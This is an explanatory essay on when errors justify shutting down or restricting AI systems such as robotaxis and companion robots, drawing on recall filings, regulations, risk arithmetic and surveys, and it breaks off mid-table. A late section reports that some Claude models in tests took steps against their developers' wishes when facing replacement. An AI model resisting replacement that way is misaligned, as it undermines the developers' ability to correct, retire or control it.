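# When errors justify shutting down an AI system, and what safety testing should come before release

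## What counts as an error, a defect and a shutdown?

Shutting down an AI system means stopping it, temporarily or permanently, because of something it does wrong. The system's own safety functions, the company that runs it or a government agency may shut it down. In safety testing, a developer tries out the system before its public release, sometimes with an outside body observing, to find mistakes while they still do little harm.

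Regulators grounded aircraft and carmakers recalled cars long before either contained much software. With AI, a machine's behaviour comes partly from data rather than from written instructions, and some AI machines now work where they can injure people. Driverless cars are the most developed case. Social robots are smaller and slower, but they operate within arm's reach of people who may be very old, very young or ill. In public debate about both kinds of machine, people often confuse a wrong move with the flaw that caused it, or a software update with a ban.

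### Driverless cars and social robots

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within its operating domain, with no human ready to take over. The operating domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and tasks that engineers designed the machine for or an authority approved it for. For a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, it might be the streets of one city, day or night, except in snow.

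Driver assistance is a different product from automated driving. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), classifies vehicles using a scale of levels from the engineering society SAE International. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed and a Level 2 system helps with both at once. At both levels, the human driver must stay fully engaged throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take back control on request. At Level 4, the system does all the driving in certain circumstances and everyone inside is a passenger. At Level 5, it does so in all circumstances. American regulators count Level 3 as automated driving, but the narrower definition above excludes it because an error matters differently when someone in the car is supposed to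 correct it.

Confusing assistance with automation also distorts accident figures. In *Death by AI*, Lauri Tuovinen searched three public databases of AI incidents for deaths and near-deaths and found well over 30 fatal accidents under the heading of autonomous vehicles. Most involved Teslas, and in many it was unclear whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance, was switched on. Anyone who counts all such records as "deaths from self-driving cars" is counting some human errors as machine errors.

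A social robot is built to interact with people through speech, gesture or touch, as a companion, carer, guide or toy. Paro, a furry robotic seal that responds to stroking, is used mostly in dementia care. Casio's Moflin is a pet robot small enough to hold in two hands. Intuition Robotics designed ElliQ, a tabletop device, to hold conversations with older people who live alone. None of these robots could run anyone over, but a battery can catch fire in a user's lap, and a companion that misses a call for help can do serious harm. Social robots also have operating domains. A robot may be fit for a care home's day room with staff present but unfit for a flat where its user is alone all night.

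### Error, defect, harm

An error is an output or action of the machine that is wrong for its situation, whether or not it harms anyone. A defect is a lasting property of the hardware, software or design that makes errors or harm likely to recur.

A case from late 2025 shows the difference between an error and a defect. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo told the regulator that some of its robotaxis had stopped for such buses and then set off again too early. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the behaviour appeared with a software release of 20 August 2025. Each early start was an error, while the defect was in the release, which 3,067 vehicles carried. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the defect, all from a period of about seven weeks, and of no collisions,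 so injury figures alone would not have revealed the problem.

An error doesn't always point to a defect. If a guide robot mishears a name once because a door slams, it has made an error, but there may be no defect worth looking for. An AI system can also be involved in harm without making an error, as when a drunk driver hits a robotaxi from behind while it waits at a red light.

Judging whether an action was "wrong for its situation" requires a standard. The law provides one for school buses, but often there is none, so some disputes about whether a machine made an error are really about what it should have been doing. For example, people may disagree about how long a companion robot should wait before it calls a relative about someone who has stopped answering. If it calls too soon, it will raise a false alarm every time the person naps, but if it waits too long, it will be useless in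 an emergency.

Engineers use "error" more narrowly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes how ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, links faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. It may appear as an error, a gap between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and the error may lead to a failure, where the part stops doing what its designers intended. For example, a damaged lens would be the fault, a wrong distance to the car ahead would be the error, and brakes that never come on would be the failure. In the everyday sense, which is more useful for deciding about shutdown, the missed braking is also an error.

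### Three sources of failure

A hardware fault is the failure of a physical part, such as a sensor, motor or battery. In October 2025 Tesla recalled 12,963 cars because the contactor, the high-voltage switch for the car's power, could suddenly open and leave the driver without propulsion. Tesla estimated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V690* (2025) that about 1% of the cars, or roughly 130, had the defect. The remedy was to replace the contactor. In a companion robot, the equivalent might be a worn arm gear that makes the robot drop what it is holding.

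A software fault is a mistake in the code or its configuration, present in every copy that runs it. In the school bus case, Waymo had already given its cars features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, and these had caused no such trouble before. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, it sometimes computed that a waiting car was blocking the bus, and moved the car on. In a robot that gives medication reminders, a software fault could be clock code that mishandles the change to summer time, so that every user in the country gets the evening reminder an hour late.

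A machine has a performance insufficiency when it works as built but its perception or judgment is not good enough for the situation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain lighting. Waymo reported a more complex case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The filing names no broken part or coding mistake. It does not use the term "performance insufficiency", but the description fits. A robot also has a performance insufficiency if its speech recognition works well on clear voices but misses a cry for help from someone whose speech is slurred by a stroke.

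The border between the last two is debatable. The school bus software arguably also ran exactly as written but judged badly. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" broadly enough to cover fog and rain, because these corrupt a sensor's output just as a broken component does. A separate standard, ISO 21448, distinguishes insufficiencies from faults because they need different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes two drawbacks of this distinction: engineers must keep two sets of procedures consistent, and it remains unclear how to validate a safety concept under ISO 26262 when the sensors are noisy.

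The distinction is worth making in decisions about shutdown because a software fault can often be traced to a specific release. Waymo could trace the school bus behaviour to one release and confine the recall to software from 20 August to 5 November 2025. In such a case, reverting to an older version may be an option. The flood recall covers systems produced from March 2022 onwards, across two generations, so there was no earlier, better version to return to.

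Software faults and performance insufficiencies are present in every copy at once. Waymo gave the share of affected units as 100% in both of its filings and in an earlier one covering 1,212 units, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). A worn gear, by contrast, can fail in one robot years before the same part fails in another. Tesla's contactors fall in between, because they came from a bad batch that affected more than one car but not all of them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, separates "random hardware failures" from "systematic failures" largely for this reason.

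Engineers guard against random failures by installing two copies of a component. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* explains that this does little against a systematic failure, because both copies misbehave in the same way. Only a change to the design, the process or the function removes the cause. ISO illustrates a related problem with two temperature sensors. The system compares their readings and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more, but if both drift together, the difference stays small and the check misses the fault. Similarly, two cameras feeding the same recognition software can agree and both be wrong.

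Learned behaviour can also give every copy of a system the same flaws. The Institution of Engineering and Technology warns in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that an algorithm inherits the imperfections of the data behind it. The institution advises using such a system only in environments where it has been validated, which makes restricting the operating domain a safety measure. Because the copies are identical, a repair can also be applied to all of them. Waymo updated its whole affected fleet in 12 days.

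### From a brief stop to permanent withdrawal

Suppose a camera used in a fleet of robotaxis misreads wet speed limit signs. At night, a film of water scatters the headlights, and the camera reads a 30 mph limit as 80. The cause could be a leaking seal on one car, a wrong image-processing setting in all of them, or a recognition network trained on too few wet signs. At first nobody knows which. The possible responses vary in severity.

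The mildest kind of shutdown is a protective stop, in which one machine halts until it is safe to go on. A robot arm, for example, stops when it touches someone. A car needs a sensible place to stop, so the usual aim is a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip should not continue. If the camera misreads the wet 30 sign as 80, the car will pull over only if something registers a problem, such as a conflict with the 30 on the stored map. If the camera reads 80 with high confidence and nothing contradicts it, the car speeds up.

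The next option is a software update. The developer might give the map priority over the camera whenever it rains. The advantage is that the fleet keeps running, but engineers need time to write and check the change, and every car still has the defect until then. If the cause turns out to be the leaking seal, a software update won't stop water from reaching the lens.

A restriction removes part of the operating domain, such as driving in the rain, and leaves the rest running. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to reduce the number of cars, limit where, when and in what weather they drive, or require a test driver on board. The DMV announced these powers in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company can also restrict its own cars, as Waymo did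 on the day of the flood incident. While it was still developing a final remedy, it kept its cars away from times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The responses are ordered by severity rather than by time, so a restriction may come before an update.

Suspension halts all operation until the developer meets stated conditions. It would make sense for a self-driving car that misreads wet road signs if the car began misreading signs on dry nights too, because restricting it to dry weather would no longer prevent the errors. The California DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before suspending a permit, but it can suspend one immediately when it finds an imminent hazard.

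Withdrawal is permanent removal from use. If the camera cannot resolve a wet sign at any setting, and the car cannot drive safely without it, the design has to be withdrawn. Revoking a permit is slightly weaker than withdrawal, because California's rules allow the department to lift a revocation once it is satisfied that the manufacturer has dealt with the deficiencies.

"Recall" has no fixed place on the scale from error to shutdown. In car law, it is a formal duty to remedy a safety defect in products already in use. The duty extends to automated driving software because NHTSA counts an automated driving system as motor vehicle equipment. A recall is often a software update, sometimes one that is already finished. Waymo completed the school bus update on 17 November 2025, decided on a recall on 2 December and filed the papers on 10 December, by which time every affected car had the new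 software. *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), a report in the trade magazine Campus Safety, said the recall "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road", but Waymo's filing records no such removal.

Writers on AI ethics can use "recall" to mean something more severe. Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* treats it as a last resort against unacceptable risk, but the measures available for software range from a patch to remote deactivation. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline about a recall whether any machine was shut down.

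The ladder raises the questions of when a machine's mistakes justify restricting, suspending or withdrawing it, and what its developer and independent bodies should have tested before release. These questions belong together because anything left untested before release is tested afterwards, among people who never agreed to take part. Waymo rolled out its August release widely in mid-September 2025, and the first known case of a Waymo vehicle starting past a school bus too early followed on 22 September. Media reports prompted the federal investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened on 17 October.

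## Is making errors a good enough reason to shut a machine down?

Human drivers make errors every day, and nearly all of them keep their licences. If authorities stopped every machine after its first error, no machine would run for long. An error alone is therefore a poor reason to shut a machine down. The serious arguments for a shutdown include a further reason: the machine's replacement would do less harm, the wrong people bear the risk, nobody is held responsible for the injuries, or nobody knows what caused the error.

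### Would the replacement do less harm?

On the comparative view, an authority should shut a machine down only if whatever replaces it does less harm. For a robotaxi, the replacement is usually a car with a human driver. The best-known argument of this kind is in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. The report is about when regulators should allow driverless cars on the roads, but much of its reasoning also applies to removing them.

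Kalra and Groves compared a policy that allows self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios, varying factors such as how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save an estimated 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only an estimated 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them.

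Part of the gain comes from replacing worse drivers straight away, and part from the cars improving as they drive more miles. A suspension would interrupt both. But the improvement is an assumption. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast safety will change and only calculates deaths from the hypotheses a user enters. Real software can also get worse, as Waymo's did around school buses with its August 2025 release. The two policies in RAND's example are also 20 years apart. A halt of a few weeks would hardly change the number of lives saved by 2070, so these figures are a weak argument against a short suspension.

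The exception would be a halt, or a crash, that made the public distrust the cars for years. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash could bring the whole industry to a standstill, and said the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle start-up, and stated that he had no influence on the report.

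Some versions of the comparative view go further. In a 2023 Project Syndicate commentary, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse observed that one could argue for putting the latest driverless cars on city streets now, even if they are less safe than the average human driver, because of the lives they will save later. The philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) reject that argument in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. They hold that selling driverless cars is unethical until the cars are safer than human drivers. They also argue that once the cars are safer for third parties, the law should forbid humans to drive.

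Both pairs compare harms but disagree about how long a period to count them over. Counting over decades can excuse almost any present injury rate if the promised future is good enough. It also puts today's pedestrians at risk for the safety of people who will cross the road in 2050. The shorter period is usually the right one for a shutdown decision, because the fleet can come back once its developer has removed the defect.

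### Who bears the risk, and who answers for it?

The total number of casualties doesn't show who gets hurt. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which road deaths fall by half but pedestrian deaths double. A robotaxi's passengers choose the ride and benefit from it, whereas a pedestrian in front of it has not agreed to the risk. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes that the risk a vehicle imposes on someone should depend partly on how vulnerable that person is and whether they consented. As a possible real example of unequal risk, Singer and Tse mention 2019 research suggesting that driverless cars were worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin, perhaps because developers had trained the software in places where few such people lived.

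However, pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. Sparrow and Howard think that people have only a weak right to impose risks on others without consent, but they admit that every driver does it and that the law allows it. If a robotaxi replaces a more dangerous driver, the pedestrian's risk goes down, and it is hard to see what complaint remains. Lack of consent matters most where the machine makes somebody worse off, so risks need to be compared for each group as well as overall. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls.

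Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue against relying on total harm alone in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They accept that a machine should do no more harm than human drivers, but argue that this isn't enough. In one of their examples, road deaths fall by half, but everyone the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Stopping the cars would double the number of deaths, which is a good reason to keep them running if the only choice is between the whole fleet and none of it. But an operator could keep the cars away from school buses, which would protect the children without giving up the lives saved elsewhere.

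Another objection is that every car in a fleet shares the same software flaws, so they can all repeat the same error. Defector's opinion piece *When An AI Agent Tries To Kill You, Who Goes To Jail?* says that unless somebody stops the cars, they will "just keep crashing into the same damn person over and over".

Crash totals include repeated crashes only after they happen. If 1,000 cars each have a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing today, there will be one crash on average, and ten would be extremely unlikely. If the cars instead share a flaw with a 1-in-1,000 chance of making all of them crash today, the average is still one, but there will most likely be no crashes, with a small chance of 1,000. The fleet's record would be perfect until the day the flaw caused them all to crash. Koopman and Widen give a city-wide power cut and a bad software update as possible triggers, and they warn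 that forecasts that assume independent failures could then be worthless.

However, one update can also repair the whole fleet, whereas nobody can retrain a million human drivers at once. So the repetition of an error across the fleet is a reason to act fast when a serious shared flaw is found, but a much weaker reason to keep machines off the road in case they have one.

The last objection to totals is about responsibility. A driver who runs a red light and kills somebody cannot use a spotless record as a defense. Koopman and Widen write that saving 1,000 lives does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". If a computer kills somebody the same way while the car's owner sleeps in the back, American law is unclear about who should be held responsible. Koopman and Widen want courts to hold the computer driver to the human standard of care and to treat the manufacturer as the responsible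 party.

That would be sensible, but it is an argument for liability and doesn't require a shutdown. A court can make a company pay while its cars keep running. Stopping the cars to punish the company would also put riders and pedestrians at greater risk if human drivers are worse. But if nobody can be held liable, the company has less reason to prevent injuries because it doesn't have to pay for them, and the threat of suspension may be the only pressure left.

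NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, looks for "unreasonable risk" rather than deciding by totals. Koopman and Widen point out that in practice it judges one feature or behaviour at a time. It considers how severe and likely the harm is, how useful the product is and whether a safer design was feasible. This approach leads more naturally to correcting or restricting one behaviour than to banning a vehicle.

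### When nobody knows the cause

A precautionary rule would stop the machine whenever something has gone wrong and nobody can explain it. *Can Robots Be Trusted?*, a 2015 ACM Ubiquity blog post, discusses a hospital case that shows the rule's appeal. An automated system for preventing medication errors at the University of California, San Francisco caught many mistakes and reduced the number of patients harmed. But each of its several layers of checks had a gap, and one day an error passed through all of them. A teenager received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic and nearly died. The doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse had all trusted the system too much to question it.

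Bob Wachter, a doctor at the hospital, wanted to borrow a practice from Toyota's factories, where any worker who suspects a problem can stop the production line. Even if the hospital did better on average than it had with its previous system, that would not count against stopping the new one, because people would stop it when they no longer knew what it would do next.

But stopping a robotaxi fleet may send its riders home with tired or drunk drivers, whereas a factory that stops its production line loses some cars. The ACM Ubiquity post makes the same point with an Amtrak derailment in 2015. The train took a curve at over 100 mph, more than twice the limit, and eight people died. Amtrak had not yet installed the automatic system that would have slowed the train on that stretch. If both stopping and continuing can kill people, an instruction to be careful doesn't settle which to choose.

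The precautionary argument is stronger as a claim about evidence. A low crash rate last month is a reason to expect a low rate next month only if the machine and its surroundings stay much the same, and an unexplained failure casts doubt on that. How much doubt justifies a shutdown depends on what would be lost by stopping the machine, which is easier to judge with some numbers.

### A worked example

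The following fleet is invented. Its robotaxis drive 9 million miles a month on city streets and 1 million on freeways. In the city they have 1 injury crash per million miles, where human drivers would have 4. On freeways a defect gives them 5 per million, where human drivers would have 2. Assume at first that everyone who loses a robotaxi ride makes the same trip in a car with a human driver. The number of injury crashes in a month is then:

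- Carrying on: 9 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 14
- Full suspension: 9 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 38
- Freeway restriction: 9 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 11

Barring the robotaxis from freeways works better than leaving the fleet alone or shutting it down, because it keeps them where they are safer than people and removes them where they are more dangerous. Someone might leave the fleet alone after looking only at the totals, 14 against 38, or stop it after looking only at the defect, which makes a robotaxi 2.5 times as dangerous as a person. The restriction might do even better if the robotaxis could make some of the same trips on city streets.

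The ranking depends on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each figure is the number of injury crashes in a month, except in the last row, which covers only the week before the fix, counted as a quarter of a month.

| Situation | Carrying on | Freeway restriction | Full suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders switch to human drivers | 14 | 11 | 38 |
| Riders switch to trains that injure nobody | 14 | 9 | 0 |
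| The defect also raises the city rate to 5 | 50 | 47 | 38 |
| A fix is a week away | 3.5 | 2.75 | 9.5 |

Full suspension is much better than the freeway restriction if all riders switch to trains. If some go back to human drivers instead, suspension is better only when more than three quarters take the train. That is conceivable in a city with a dense rail network but unlikely in a suburb at two in the morning.

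The precautionary argument is strongest in the third row. Suppose nobody knows whether the defect will spread to city driving. If it would raise the city rate to 5, suspension is better only if the probability of a spread is above 75%. If it would raise the rate to 13, a probability above 25% is enough. The worse the possible outcome, the less likely it has to be to justify suspension, which is roughly what defenders of precaution have in mind. But even here a small suspicion doesn't justify a long stop. A needless suspension leads to 27 more injury crashes a month than the restriction would, or 0.9 a day. Suspending for three days while engineers check the city software would lead to about 3 more. An unknown cause is therefore a much better reason for a short stop with a deadline than for an open-ended one.

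The restriction is probably worth the trouble even when a fix is a week away, though a company might reasonably question it, since it would be expected to prevent less than one crash in that time. Freeway crashes happen at high speed, and fixes arrive late. If the week turns into two months, the restriction would be expected to prevent 6 crashes.

These figures don't show who is hurt. Suppose human drivers would injure a pedestrian in 6 of their 36 city crashes, while robotaxis would injure one in each of their 9. The robotaxis would prevent 27 city crashes but injure 3 more pedestrians. The European recommendation would rule this out, while the comparative view would allow it. Banning the robotaxis from freeways wouldn't prevent these injuries, which happen on city streets. The operator would have to slow the cars near crossings or keep them out of crowded streets, and a regulator should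 probably require that before resorting to suspending the fleet, which would lead to 27 more crashes.

### What should tip the decision?

The calculation counted every injury crash equally, whether it caused a bruise or a death. If an average freeway crash is three times as bad as a city crash, carrying on does as much harm as 24 city crashes and the freeway restriction does as much as 15, so the gap grows from 3 to 9. Severity can justify an early restriction even when there are few crashes. It can also justify acting before anyone is injured, as in the school bus case.

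Whether the error will recur matters just as much. The example assumes a defect, but a real authority would see only five crashes in a million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have five or more crashes in about one month out of twenty by chance. A short-term crash count is therefore weak grounds for a shutdown unless an investigation finds something that would make the crashes happen again. But even one crash can justify a shutdown if its cause is present in every car.

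An operator who knows the cause of a fault also knows what a restriction should cover. A freeway is easy to exclude because it is on the map and doesn't move. Rain is harder, since the cars must detect it or the operator must rely on a forecast. If a fault appears only in a combination of glare, wet paint and a turning lorry, the operator can't reliably exclude those conditions, and the practical choice is to keep the cars running or suspend them.

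The right comparison depends on what would replace the machine, which isn't always the average driver in the average car. Koopman and Widen imagine a driverless car that has 10% fewer fatal crashes only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same car with a person driving would be safer still. That is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to switch off the driving software and keep the car. For a city deciding about robotaxis, the relevant comparison is whatever riders would actually use instead.

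These figures come largely from the developer, so the decision also depends on its honesty. The invented company would have to hide more than three quarters of its city injury crashes before full suspension became better than the freeway restriction. Hiding that many would be hard to keep up. A false account of the cause is easier to give and does more damage, because nobody outside the company can then judge whether the defect will spread. Gaps in public data make this worse. Koopman and Widen complained in 2024 that manufacturers' crash reports to the American regulator left out details such as the location of the crash, without which an outsider couldn't separate freeway crashes from city ones. Suspending a company that has misled its regulator is therefore defensible even if its published record is good.

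The same factors apply to social robots, but they often lead to a different decision. If a clock fault makes a companion robot's medication reminders an hour late, switching off every robot would leave some users with no reminder at all. It would be better to disable the reminders and telephone the people who depend on them, since the robots can still hold conversations. A battery that may catch fire in a user's lap is a stronger reason to take the robots out of use, because their software can't contain the danger and users can safely go without them for a few days. Some people become attached to their robots, but losing one for that long is a small harm compared with a burn. The hardest case is a robot that sometimes misses a call for help from someone who lives alone. It is worse than a night nurse but better than nothing, so the maker needs to know which of the two would replace it.

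### How much safer do people want machines to be?

In surveys, people consistently want machines to be far safer than human drivers. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with a total of 4,566 Americans. In the first, they asked half of the 1,745 participants how much safer than the average human a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human taxi driver. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer, the threshold that Kalra and Groves favoured.

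One explanation is that people overrate themselves. In the same study, the median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Someone who believes that would expect a car slightly better than the average driver to drive worse than they do. But this is only part of the explanation. In the third study, 1,925 online participants said what share of human drivers their taxi would have to outperform. The average answer was 79% if the taxi was self-driving and 68% if a human drove it. Some participants were also told that most people overrate their own driving. They then rated themselves lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not detectably change.

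Liu, Wang and Vincent found a similar gap in South Korea and China, though less directly, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. They showed each participant a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether each was acceptable. One group answered about human driving and another about self-driving cars. The researchers then calculated how rare deaths had to be for the same share of each group to accept the risk. Deaths from self-driving cars had to be 5.5 times rarer in the Korean sample of 549 and 4.7 times rarer in the Chinese sample of 499. For injuries, the figures were 4.0 and 2.4. The Chinese answers about deaths had already appeared in Liu, Yang and Xu's *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019), so the two papers aren't independent evidence for China.

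The invented fleet is a borderline case by this standard. It has 14 injury crashes where human drivers would have 38, which makes it 2.7 times as safe. That meets the figure from the Chinese sample but not the Korean one. If the fleet stays off freeways, it is 4 times as safe as human drivers and also just meets the Korean figure.

People also seem to judge an error more harshly when a machine makes it, although the evidence is less consistent. In another study by Liu and colleagues, 292 Chinese students imagined a taxi ride. They were less willing to accept the risk when the driver was a computer, even though they had read that it was exactly as safe as the average human. Lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. Shariff and colleagues suggest that betrayal may add to the difference, and they cite an experiment in which people awarded higher damages for a fire started by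 a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. A car advertised as a lifesaver may provoke the same anger when it kills. However, a paper from the same group of researchers is titled *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Harsher judgment of machines may therefore depend on whether a human is nearby to blame.

Americans remain wary of driverless cars. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 American adults, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 7% thought a driverless car was. As pedestrians at a crossing, 61% would rather meet a human driver and 11% a driverless car. Riding in one may make people less wary. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 40% of those who had taken a ride would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one,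 compared with 5% of everyone else. But people who were already comfortable with the cars were probably also quicker to try them.

An authority shouldn't copy these thresholds directly into a shutdown rule. Most of the questions were about whether people would ride in such a car, and someone may refuse a ride without wanting the whole fleet off the road. Taken literally, the answers would also require Korea to ban ordinary cars, because half of the Korean participants would accept at most one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, and the real rate was about eight times as high.

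But the surveys matter to the decision in two ways. First, if a crash leads people to abandon a safer machine for years, the resulting deaths should count in the comparison, as Kalra recognised. Second, public opinion is the nearest thing to consent that pedestrians can give. In a survey by the University of Texas at Austin, three in four Americans thought that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. A city that has debated and approved a robotaxi service can better justify it to an injured pedestrian than a city that was never consulted.

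### Could a shutdown wrong the machine?

If a machine could have interests of its own, ending it might be a harm to count alongside the others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, takes this possibility seriously enough to have adopted some precautions. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also cites a safety concern, that some Claude models in tests took steps against their developers' wishes when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company promised to keep the weights of retired models, meaning the learned numbers that define them, and to interview each model about its retirement. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. Anthropic retires models because keeping them available is costly and complex,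 so these cases don't show how to weigh a model's interests against injuries to people, but they do suggest an inexpensive way to avoid most of the conflict. An operator can stop a dangerous machine at once and keep a copy of its software, which makes any harm to the machine largely reversible. The concern is weaker still for a robotaxi, whose driving software expresses no preferences about its future.

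## How can anyone show that a machine is safer than the people it replaces?

Comparing a robotaxi fleet with human drivers requires knowing how often each crashes per mile on similar roads. The rarer a type of crash is, the more miles a fleet must drive before one is likely to happen. Road crashes killed 32,719 Americans in 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet three times as dangerous would probably still drive its first 10 million miles without killing anyone.

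### The rule of three

A fleet that has driven n miles without a death may have been lucky, so its true death rate could still be well above zero. A useful measure is the highest death rate at which n miles without a death would still be plausible.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is r, the chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. Statisticians usually treat an outcome as implausible if it would happen less than 5% of the time, so the next step is to find the rate at which a death-free run has a 5% chance:

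- e^(−rn) = 0.05
- rn = ln 20 ≈ 3
- r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of an event that hasn't occurred in n miles is about 3/n. A fleet with 100 million death-free miles has therefore ruled out rates above 3 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still nearly three times the human rate of 1.09. To rule out rates above the human one, it needs about 275 million death-free miles. This is the best-known figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, who calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

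The required mileage rises as the human death rate falls, from 250 million miles at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles to 300 million at 1.0. A national rate also mixes city streets with freeways and country roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives a closer benchmark for robotaxis. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In the four urban areas where Waymo ran driverless cars between 2021 and 2024, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles off the freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which gives a requirement of 136 million miles under the rule of three. The rate is higher than the national 1.09 partly because it counts vehicles, so a crash in which two cars collide and one person dies counts twice. Counting vehicles is right for judging a fleet,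 because the fleet's own record also has one entry for each of its cars in a fatal crash.

After one fatal crash, the average used in the calculation rises from 3 to 4.7, because at an average of 4.7, one crash or none would occur only 5% of the time. The table gives the averages for higher numbers of crashes.

| Events so far | Number that replaces 3 | Miles needed to match 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed to match 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million |
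|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million | 352 million |

By the same arithmetic, a companion robot's maker needs about 300 realistic test calls without a miss to be 95% confident that the robot misses fewer than 1 in 100 calls for help. If the robot misses one, the maker needs about 470 calls in total.

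These figures only show that a machine is no worse than the benchmark. Measuring its death rate takes far more driving. A count that averages x typically varies by about √x through chance, so a precise estimate needs many deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would require (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet that was 20% safer than people would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it, and one that was only 5% safer would need 215 billion.

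The RAND report *Driving to Safety* concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. That is clearly right for deaths. But injuries and minor crashes are much more common, and a large difference between machine and human drivers takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. Waymo has now driven far enough for a useful comparison on those measures.

### What did the insurance institute find?

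The main obstacle to the IIHS comparison was that companies and people report different incidents. Until June 2025, NHTSA's reporting order made companies report even trivial contacts, such as a robotaxi scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers don't call the police about contacts like that, and they fail to report many crashes that they should.

Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports one by one. They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, had a human driving or involved no real crash, along with two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the door. They answered "yes" or "maybe"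 for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, or between 60% and 75% lower after allowing for chance. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
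|---|---|---|---|---|---|
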